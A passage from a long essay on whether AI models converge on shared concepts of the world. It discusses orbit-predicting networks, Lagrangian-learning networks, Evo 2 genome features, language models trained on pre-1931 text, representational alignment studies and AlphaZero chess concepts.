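
Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the design of the network and made three changes.

1. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had cut each axis into 7,000 bins and started each bin with an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions off the finished codes, they got an R² of just 0.86.
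2. They added random errors to the past positions during training. Without these, small mistakes built up as the network predicted from its own predictions, and simulated planets fell into the Sun or flew off into space.
3. They shortened the network's memory from 100 past positions to two.

The first two changes made the predictions more accurate but did not produce Newton's force. To find out what the network had learned, Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers gives a chosen quantity.

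| Positions the network could use | Force (R²) | Shape and direction of the ellipse (R²) | Predictions far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | Better |
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Worse |

A short memory favours learning force, as a simple example shows. Suppose a planet moves at speed 1 in a circle of radius 1 around the Sun, and the network sees its position every 0.2 units of time. The last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). If the planet kept going in a straight line, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). It will actually be at (0.980, 0.199), which is 0.040 further towards the Sun's side. That gap is the acceleration, 1, multiplied by the square of the time step, 0.2². A network with two positions can work out the straight-line part by simple arithmetic, so it only has left to learn the Sun's pull. A network with 100 positions can instead fit the whole curve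 and extend it.

The same data and the same task therefore led to Kepler's quantities or Newton's, depending on how much memory the network had. The convergent abstraction hypothesis predicts this, because memory is one of the pressures on a learner. The network with Kepler's ellipses predicted more accurately than the one with Newton's quantities. Physicists preferred Newton's theory partly because they wanted one law for planets, moons and cannonballs, which the network's task did not require.

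A defender of natural abstractions can reply that the two networks are more similar than they look. The first 50 positions of an orbit are enough to work out the ellipse, and so are the last 50. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the ellipse is therefore redundant, and any model that fully explains how the two halves are connected must determine it. The planet's position and velocity do determine it, so the ellipse is available to the short-memory network too. The reply is correct, but it concerns what someone could compute from the network, whereas the probes showed a difference in which quantities were easy to read.

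Liu and colleagues also gave the networks a lot of help. They placed the Sun at the centre of the coordinates, which human astronomers took a long time to do. They gave the Sun the same mass in every simulation, so the network did not need a concept of mass. They limited the network's memory to two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two. They also point out that a probe finds only what the researcher knows to look for, so the table cannot rule out a third description that nobody has thought of. Vafa's team had warned that when a network's internal numbers contain several descriptions, such probes cannot identify which one it uses.

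### Many networks and 172 terms

Physicists have two standard ways to summarise a mechanical system in a single function. The Hamiltonian is usually the kinetic energy plus the potential energy (T + V), and the Lagrangian is usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy (T − V). Each has a rule for getting an equation of motion from the function's derivatives, which measure how fast the function changes as its inputs change.

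Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built a network that could use either recipe or a mixture of others. For each physical system, one part learned a function of position and velocity. A final layer, which all the systems shared, then predicted the acceleration from 172 terms built from that function's derivatives. Each "scientist" was a copy of this network with different random starting values.

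Fu and colleagues began with a weight on a spring. In suitable units its acceleration is −x, where x is its position, but one network used about 42 terms to express it. Most of these terms turned out to be redundant. When the learned function has no powers higher than squares, its second derivatives are constants, so dozens of different-looking terms are all multiples of x.

They then added a pendulum, a body moving under gravity, and a spring obeying relativity. As the systems accumulated, the networks needed fewer terms. In one network, the number of terms that mattered for the first spring fell from 20 to 6. The shared layer had to work for every system at once, which ruled out terms that had suited only one. Some networks that had worked on the early systems failed on later ones, while others recovered from early failures.

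The function the networks learned also depended on the complexity of the systems. With only the spring and the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks learned a function resembling the Hamiltonian. With more complex systems, most switched to something like the Lagrangian. For the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, the Lagrangian description matched the networks' calculations with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the Hamiltonian. The difference was smaller for the relativistic spring, where both scored above 0.999.

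Fu and colleagues explain the switch by the form of the data. The Hamiltonian recipe requires momentum, but the networks received velocity. For a body of mass 1 at low speed the two are equal, so either recipe works. In relativity they differ, and only the Lagrangian recipe can use velocity directly. This explains the relativistic systems well, but not the body moving under gravity, where momentum and velocity were still equal. It also implies that the switch is not evidence that the Lagrangian is the better theory, since the networks might have ended up with the Hamiltonian if they had received momentum instead.

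The early preference for the Hamiltonian means even less. For the spring, the Lagrangian's derivative with respect to position is −x. The Hamiltonian's is x, which its recipe then reverses to −x. The final layer can learn either sign, so the two "theories" differ here by little more than a sign convention.

To measure agreement between networks, Fu and colleagues reduced each network's active terms to the one combination that varied most, and found that these combinations were strongly correlated across 50 networks. They concluded that two AI scientists agree. But they also report that in the simpler systems this combination is mostly the true acceleration. Networks that predict the acceleration correctly will therefore agree on this measure however they compute it. Quine made the same point with his example of the clipped bushes.

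The networks' shared design further limits the result. They all had to describe each system by a single function and its derivatives, an idea that took physicists more than a century after Newton to develop, and the terms for both recipes were on the list from the start. The networks also relied on different terms when Fu and colleagues introduced harder systems first. The better-supported finding is that more varied data leaves fewer workable descriptions. Both the natural and the convergent hypotheses predict that, and learners this similar cannot help to choose between them.

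### Genes in a model that has read only DNA

Biologists disagree about where some genes begin and end, and their catalogues influence one another. A model trained on raw DNA can provide partly independent evidence. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world without biologists' labels for genes or proteins.

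The AI company Goodfire helped examine what Evo 2 had learned. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the internal numbers Evo 2 produces as it reads each letter. A sparse autoencoder rewrites those numbers as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a long list. The researchers then compared the places where each feature was active with the places biologists had marked.

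They found features that matched coding sequences (the parts of DNA that specify proteins), the boundaries between exons and introns, and the genes for two kinds of RNA that help build proteins. Others matched shapes within the protein, such as spirals and sheets. Another matched prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's. The 2025 preprint said that Evo 2 "autonomously learns" such features. The published paper says, more cautiously, that the model "learns representations associated with" them.

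Evo 2 provides some of the better evidence for natural abstractions, at least for coding sequences and exon boundaries. It was trained only to predict the next letter of DNA, without microscope observations, textbooks or a medical goal. It could find these divisions because cells make them. Cells read coding DNA three letters at a time and cut introns out of their RNA, and both processes leave statistical traces in the sequence.

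But these features mark parts of genes, and a feature that marks coding sequence does not show whether two neighbouring stretches belong to one gene or two, which is what biologists dispute. A more direct test would take the protein-coding genes on which the human gene catalogues differ and check whether Evo 2 treats them like the undisputed ones.

The search for matches also favours human concepts. Goodfire concentrated on layer 26 of the model because its features looked the most biologically interesting at first. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), which reuses the same autoencoder, reports that it has 32,768 features. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of resembling a given label by accident, about 33 would do so. For this reason, the paper treats features as only candidates when it used the same data to pick and display them. Many of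 the labels are not an independent check either, because biologists often mark genes with programs that look for the same statistical patterns the model can learn.

*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested one of the best-known matches on new genomes. The prophage feature was clean in some bacteria but noisy or active in the wrong places in others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.636. A classifier trained on labelled prophages, using the same model's internal numbers, scored 0.680. The feature therefore does track prophages, but less accurately than a few well-chosen pictures suggest.

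The labels researchers choose can determine what they find. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) compared 8,192 features from a smaller model trained on the human genome with one kind of label, the sites where certain proteins attach to DNA and switch genes on or off. That comparison could show whether the model had the human concept of such sites, but not what the unmatched features were for.

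*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) ran a wider search on Geneformer, a model of which genes are active in a cell. Of the 82,525 features it found, 52.4% matched at least one entry in five biological databases. The other 39,284 may be noise, biology that nobody has described, or summaries that are useful to the model but not to a person. These unmatched features are more informative than the matched ones, because pluralists and defenders of natural abstractions would expect different things from them, but they are also much harder to study. Geneformer cannot be used to test whether a model would form the concept of a gene on its own, because its input is already a list of genes.

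### Language models that have read only old text

A modern language model cannot show whether relativity is a natural next step from the physics of 1900, because its training data includes relativity. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much this prior exposure can affect results. Its researchers tested a model with 20 billion parameters on five cases, three historical and two they had constructed. In each case, the model had to choose which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein's relativity reinterpreted equations that Lorentz had explained by the ether. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when the names were visible, but only 48% when the researchers replaced them, which is no better than guessing. The exception was relativity, which the model still got right every time because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognizable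 whatever the symbols are called.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that telling a modern model to forget later knowledge does not reliably remove it. Several groups have instead trained models from scratch on old text. The best-known test for these models, proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is whether one trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving the model the observations available at the time and some consistency requirements, and names the Machina Mirabilis project as a recent attempt.

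The date of a model's last training text determines what it could discover. GPT-1900's text ends before physicists had either quanta or relativity. *GPT-1905*, by the developer mhla, describes a later version whose text covers Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity or the photon. The sample prompt on its page asks the model to continue the phrase "The luminiferous aether", which would test what it has learned rather than what it could discover. The text for TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), ends too late to test for the discovery of special relativity but just early enough for the finished general theory. Luo and colleagues mention Hassabis's test as a use for such models but do not run it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) also raises it as an open question.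 Its model, Talkie, was trained on text up to the end of 1930, when both relativity and quantum mechanics were already in print.

Luo and colleagues compared these models on school science questions with multiple-choice answers, where guessing gets about 25% right, and on historical events.

| | GPT-1900 | TypewriterLM | Talkie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.3 billion | 7.2 billion | 13 billion |
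| Easier science questions answered correctly | 36.7% | 43.3% | 55.8% |
| Harder science questions answered correctly | 23.9% | 27.9% | 35.6% |
| Events before the cutoff recalled with the right year | 5.6% | 6.2% | 34.5% |
| Events after the cutoff recalled, by a looser standard | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The science scores are for the base models, and the other scores are for versions tuned to answer questions. GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. A model this weak could fail to find relativity even if relativity was a likely discovery. Size is only part of the problem, since a modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 77.4% on the easier set. Old text is also scarce and badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on standard machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions.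 Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

A success would also be hard to interpret, because the model may have been trained on later text that explains the concept. Talkie can produce facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, so its training data must include some later text. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records, which sometimes date every volume of a series by the year the series began. Journals are series too, so an article on relativity could get in the same way, and a single article would be enough to compromise the test. The low leakage figures in the table are only weak evidence that little text leaked, because a model that recalls few old events will also recall few leaked ones.

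Modern ideas can also enter a model after its main training. GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written by modern language models. Levine and colleagues used a modern model to grade Talkie's answers, and after this process an earlier version answered in lists like those on a website. Luo and colleagues were stricter and built TypewriterLM's training answers only from words in old documents and a short list of common function words.

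The closest this work comes to a measured discovery is in computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues took models trained on pre-1931 text, showed them a few short Python programs, and asked them to write new ones. One prompt included a program that disguised a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the program that reversed it by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that Talkie had some grasp of undoing an operation, a concept it could have learned from the arithmetic in its old books. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example, but the models improved slowly as they grew.

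Even a large model with no leaks in its training data would test something narrower than convergence. It would start from the words, measurements and unsolved problems of human physicists, and so share with Einstein most of what could explain why they agreed. Its success would therefore not favour any of the three rival claims. The result would bear more directly on Hacking's question of whether physics as it stood in 1911 was bound to develop as it did. Lorentz had also published the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²) before Einstein's paper, so a model that wrote it down might only be repeating him. To show graders that it had reached Einstein's concept, the model would have to apply the factor to time itself, for every observer, and give up the ether's special state of rest.

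*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also proposes testing models in artificial worlds with hidden laws. Nobody has published these laws, so a model could not have learned them from a journal article in its training data. Researchers could also give different learners different senses, memories and aims, which they cannot do with the scientists of the past. Humans would still design the worlds, however, and if they preferred laws with a few tidy quantities, a network's discovery of those quantities would partly reflect that preference. Generating the laws at random would reduce this problem, although many of the resulting worlds might have no simple summary.

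## Measuring whether large models represent the world alike

A probe for force or for exons can find only the concept the researcher chose in advance. Researchers can avoid choosing a concept by comparing which things two models represent as similar. They call the degree of agreement representational alignment, and it has become the main evidence in a debate about whether large AI models are converging on the same representation of the world.

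### Counting shared neighbours

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and inputs that the network treats as alike get similar lists. Researchers compare two networks by their neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs have similar embeddings within each network. Comparing the numbers directly would be useless, because each network starts training from random values and the lists may differ in length.

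1. Give both models the same n items. If one model takes pictures and the other takes text, use pictures with captions.
2. For each item, find the k other items whose embeddings are closest to it in each model.
3. Count how many of these neighbours the two models share, and divide by k.
4. Average the result over all the items.

Suppose the items are a husky, a wolf, a poodle, a snowplough and a racing car, and k is 2. The vision model gets photographs and the language model gets captions. The photographs of the wolf and the snowplough are full of snow. The table lists each item's nearest neighbour first.

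| Item | Neighbours by photograph | Neighbours by caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Wolf, poodle | Poodle, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | Snowplough, husky | Husky, poodle | 1 of 2 |
| Poodle | Husky, wolf | Husky, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Snowplough | Wolf, racing car | Racing car, husky | 1 of 2 |
| Racing car | Snowplough, poodle | Snowplough, husky | 1 of 2 |

The models share seven neighbours out of ten, so the score is 0.7. Two unrelated models would score 0.5 on average, because each item has only four possible neighbours. If k is 1, only the poodle and the racing car have the same nearest neighbour in both models, and the score falls to 0.4, against 0.25 by chance. If k is 4, every item is a neighbour of every other, so the score is always 1. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing n and k.

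The comparison avoids Newman's objection that a bare structure fits almost any set of objects, because each photograph is paired with its own caption.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to argue that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, the training data are the shadows, and better models are supposed to recover more of what casts them. The paper connects the idea with convergent realism in the philosophy of science and cites Hardin and Rosenberg, who had argued that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field.

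Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs and training data. The models that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They then compared language models with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models, even though neither kind of model had to be trained on the other's data.

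They proposed three causes.

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that have to do more have fewer options.
- **More capacity.** If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to be able to express it.
- **A bias towards simplicity.** Many representations fit the same data, but networks tend to find simple ones, and larger networks may do so more strongly.

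The experiments on invented physicists' networks fit the first cause, since the networks needed fewer terms as the number of kinds of mechanical system grew. The planet experiments fit the second less well, because giving the network extra capacity, in the form of a longer memory, moved it from Newton's quantities to Kepler's.

Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Suppose that dogs are present at 2% of moments, leads at 1%, and both together at 0.5%. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide at only 0.02% of moments. A common kind of training makes the similarity of two embeddings approach the logarithm of the ratio between these figures, up to a constant:

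log [0.005 / (0.02 × 0.01)] = log 25 ≈ 3.2.

Suppose that every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that no two events share an image or a sentence. Any two images then occur together as often as the two matching sentences do, so a model trained on images and a model trained on sentences learn the same similarities. The argument is valid, but its condition is very strong. "A dog on a lead" describes millions of photographs, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues give themselves.

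The highest score they found between a language model and a vision model was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

Although the paper invokes Plato, the three causes it gives for convergence are pressures on learners, and the convergent abstraction hypothesis explains agreement in the same way. The paper comes closer to the natural abstraction hypothesis when it claims that these pressures lead every capable model to the same representation, whatever data it was trained on.

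### Correcting for the size of the models

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why size alone can raise models' similarity scores.

Longer embeddings can inflate the measured similarity between models. Many studies use global measures, which compare the arrangement of all the items at once. If each of 1,024 items has an embedding of several thousand numbers, parts of two models' arrangements will line up by chance. This chance agreement grows in proportion to the length of the embedding divided by the number of items. Counting shared nearest neighbours nearly avoids this problem, because chance overlap depends only on the number of neighbours counted (k) and the number of items (n).

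The number of layers can also inflate the measured similarity. A network produces a new embedding at every layer, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers, any of which could match well by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. They repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layer, on many such shuffles and set a threshold at the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. They counted only similarity above that threshold. For example, if the real score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125.

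They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models, and asked how closely each measure of similarity tracked the language model's ability.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall arrangement | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours | Which items are closest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

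The trend in overall arrangement largely disappeared, though 0.45 is still above zero. The trend in shared neighbours remained. The models' representations became increasingly alike in which items were close together, but not in how close they were. Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that capable models converge on which items are near each other.

### Comparing millions of pictures

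The surviving result came from about a thousand items, so a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not have been very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agreement would last when closer neighbours were available. If a thousand items include only one other car, the vision model and the language model may both match a photograph of a car to it. Among millions of items, the vision model may choose a car at the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make.

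They kept the original queries and enlarged the collection from which the neighbours came.

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest 1% of the collection | Stable | Stable |

Some decline was inevitable, because matching the ten nearest of 15 million items is a much finer test than matching the ten nearest of a thousand. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same enlarged collections. Models of the same kind can therefore agree on fine detail, but vision models and language models do not agree with each other at that level. Koepke and colleagues add that the ten nearest of 1,024 items are roughly the nearest 1%, so what Gröger's team called local agreement was agreement about broad categories.

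They also checked whether newer language models continued the upward trend, using 55 models. The trend partly continued when they measured ability with tests of text prediction and common sense, but levelled off when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge. In the second case, extending the old trend line predicted the new models' scores less accurately than guessing their average. They used the same vision models throughout this check, so better ones might have raised the limit.

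Short captions might have weakened the match between language and vision models, since they leave out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues had found that longer captions improved the match. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs, and the match stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. At that length, it reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models on a measure dominated by the broadest differences between pictures, but only 51–58% on a measure that ranks every pair of pictures by similarity.

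They conclude that vision and language models share a coarse layout but arrange the detail differently. Their figures don't entirely fit this conclusion. When they ranked only pictures of the same kind of thing, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between two vision models, a higher percentage than for all the pictures together.

These results count against the Platonic hypothesis more than the natural abstraction hypothesis. Because an abstraction leaves out detail, two learners can share the concept of a car without agreeing on which photographs of cars are most alike. But people choose what to photograph and what to name in captions, and they favor broad categories such as "car", so the models' agreement on these categories could have come from those choices.

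### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models are a useful comparison because many work from atomic positions or protein sequences instead of photographs and prose. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took three-dimensional coordinates as input, some took molecules written as strings of letters, and a few were ordinary language models.

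Models that read strings matched models that read coordinates more closely than language models matched vision models in the original study. This fits the mathematical argument unusually well because the test molecules were small and close to their most stable shapes. The string therefore nearly determines the coordinates, so the two kinds of input carry almost the same information.

The main experiment compared familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The familiar ones were materials from a collection that many of the models had trained on. The unfamiliar ones were molecules, many of them large, from a different collection.

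| | Familiar materials | Unfamiliar molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate models | Resembled one another | Hardly any |
| Inaccurate models | Differed from one another | Resembled one another |
| What best predicted similarity | Training data | Design of the model |

On familiar materials, the more accurately a model predicted energies, the more it resembled the best model. On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models did badly and were very similar to one another, because their embeddings left out the same important information. A researcher who measured only similarity might therefore mistake shared omissions for convergence on the truth.

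The influence of training data complicates the claim in the paper's title. Models of different designs trained on the same materials were more alike than models of the same design trained on different materials. Many of the materials models were also trained on energies that chemists had calculated with the same family of approximations, so some of their agreement may reflect the approximations rather than matter itself.

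MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules very well, but its representations did not resemble those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it had found a narrow solution, and point out that a rival did much better on a broader test. They may be right, but the evidence that the model was narrow has to come from the broader test. If researchers treated dissimilarity itself as proof of narrowness, no accurate model could count against convergence.

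### Four explanations of the agreement

Huh and colleagues attribute alignment to a shared reality. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models trained on text, images and sound have much in common, but attribute this to the human origin of the data. People experience mountains and trails together, so they mention and photograph them together. Cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and image files drop details that people rarely notice.

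Models of English, Portuguese and pictures all place dragons near serpents and monsters, even though no real dragons could have caused this agreement. The dragon example is a strong objection to the claim that alignment between models always reflects what exists, though alignment about dogs may still reflect real dogs.

A third explanation draws on the zoologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an *Umwelt*, the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. A bee's includes ultraviolet light but not red. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that two systems represent things alike to the extent that their senses, surroundings, resources and goals overlap. In their view, today's models agree with one another and with human brains because nearly all of them learn from human photographs to do human tasks. Two systems can therefore represent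 things differently without either being mistaken, as bees and people do. They allow that some representations may be universal, such as that of a solid object blocking the way, which an animal can detect by sight, touch or echo.

*Reality and Practice* offers a fourth explanation, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. On this view, categories are useful compressions whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways, and what people do with things connects vision and language. The common arrangement that models find then reflects human practice at one particular time, within physical limits.

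Despite its name, *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a different idea. It reports that, across 58 models, representations of other kinds of data move towards those of language more than the reverse. Language is the most obviously human of these kinds of data, so the result would fit the second and fourth explanations better than the first.

The four explanations overlap, since human data and human practice also reflect a physical world. They still make different predictions.

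| Explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Shared reality | Capable models with different senses and aims stay different, in consistent ways, as they improve |
| Shared human data | Models trained on records that no person selected match models trained on human data |
| Overlapping niches | Models with little in common match as closely as models with a great deal in common |
| Shared practice | Models trained on text from periods with different habits arrange everyday things identically |

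Researchers have not yet run most of these tests. Bosch and colleagues suggest training models on smell or echolocation, and comparing them with other species as well as with people. Ramidi and Scharp suggest simulated worlds in which researchers know the underlying causes, and comparisons between cultures. The models trained only on old text could help with the last row, if they become good enough.

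The existing evidence favours some kind of overlap between models over convergence on a single representation. Scientific models resemble each other most when they share training data, and models of pictures agree in detail with other models of pictures but not with models of text. But both sides can easily explain away unfavourable results. A Platonist can say that models which differ are not yet good enough, and a defender of niches can find some shared constraint behind any agreement between two systems. Bosch and colleagues come close to this when they say that systems in different surroundings may still face the same constraints at a deeper level. The niche hypothesis can be tested fairly only if researchers list the shared constraints before they measure agreement.

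Adding more models of the usual kind will not help much, because fifty-five language models trained on many of the same web pages count as far fewer than fifty-five independent cases after the correction for shared ancestry.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that no measure of alignment can settle what the shared neighbourhoods represent, because of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose part of a network responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk. It may represent dogs and sometimes make mistakes, or it may correctly represent "dog or fox at dusk". A second network that responds in the same way would match it perfectly in either case. The paper recommends looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks, which could show whether it treats responding to a fox as an error.

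### Whether better models become more like people

If better models and human brains were both approaching the same picture of reality, whatever makes models better should also make them more like brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states this prediction, but the evidence for it is mixed.

Some similarities between models and people are impressive. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Du and colleagues that analysed 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects. People and two AI models picked the odd one out of several objects. Sixty-six dimensions summarised the models' judgements. Many were easy to name, such as "animal-related", and together they matched both human judgements and activity in some brain regions. However, the models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may have picked up these similarities from people.

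In another study they describe, He and colleagues compared two language models with the brain's electrical response to each word of a story. The model that took context into account matched the brain better, with a correlation of about 0.086 versus 0.057 for the other model. Both correlations are low, so a model can improve and still be very different from people.

Bosch and colleagues cite research showing that better performance does not necessarily make a vision model more like the brain. Most vision models still rely more on texture, and less on overall shape, than people do. A model trained on more pictures may become better at its task by using cues that people ignore.

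### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned

Chess allows a cleaner test because a program can become better than any person without learning from people. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from the program's internal numbers. Many of these concepts became readable around the point in training when its knowledge of openings was growing fastest.

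AlphaZero cannot have learned those concepts from games played by humans. It had the same board, rules and goal of winning as human players, so the finding supports the convergent abstraction hypothesis. The finding is weaker evidence for natural abstractions, because people invented the game AlphaZero learned.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They searched its internal representations without specifying the concepts in advance, then taught what they found to four grandmasters using positions that illustrated each concept. All four became better at solving such positions. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), described this knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

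The study shows that a machine that surpasses people can have concepts that are new to experts and that experts can learn. It does not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are like this, because the method selected concepts that were both new and teachable. The study also included only four people, and very few others know as much chess.

### New concepts and untranslatable ones

A concept can be new and still be translatable. For example, an AI system might prove a theorem with a construction that no mathematician has seen before, and write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

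The construction is completely new but still translatable. To write it in Lean, the system has to define each new object in terms of objects Lean already has, so existing mathematical vocabulary can express the whole construction. A person still might not be able to learn it. A definition could run to a million correct lines without giving a mathematician any idea of how to use it in another problem.

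Conversely, a concept that can't be translated may still be learnable, much as people learn foreign words that have no equivalent in their own language. Kuhn argued that no modern expression translates "phlogiston", but he thought that a historian could learn to use the word as Priestley did. The standard for learning here is whether a student can apply the concept to cases the teacher never mentioned, as the Fore men did with unfamiliar birds.

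The hardest case would be a concept that people could neither define in their own terms nor learn from examples. Koepke and colleagues recall Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it, because its goals and its perceived world are too unlike ours. AlphaZero is less foreign to us than the lion, because a grandmaster who studies one of its moves already knows that the goal is to win the game.

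Successful teaching proves that a concept is learnable, but failure is weaker evidence that it isn't, since the teacher may have chosen poor examples or the pupil may have needed more time. Researchers could better estimate the limits of what people can learn from AlphaZero by drawing its concepts at random, including ones that a search for teachable concepts would exclude, and recording how many of them grandmasters learn.
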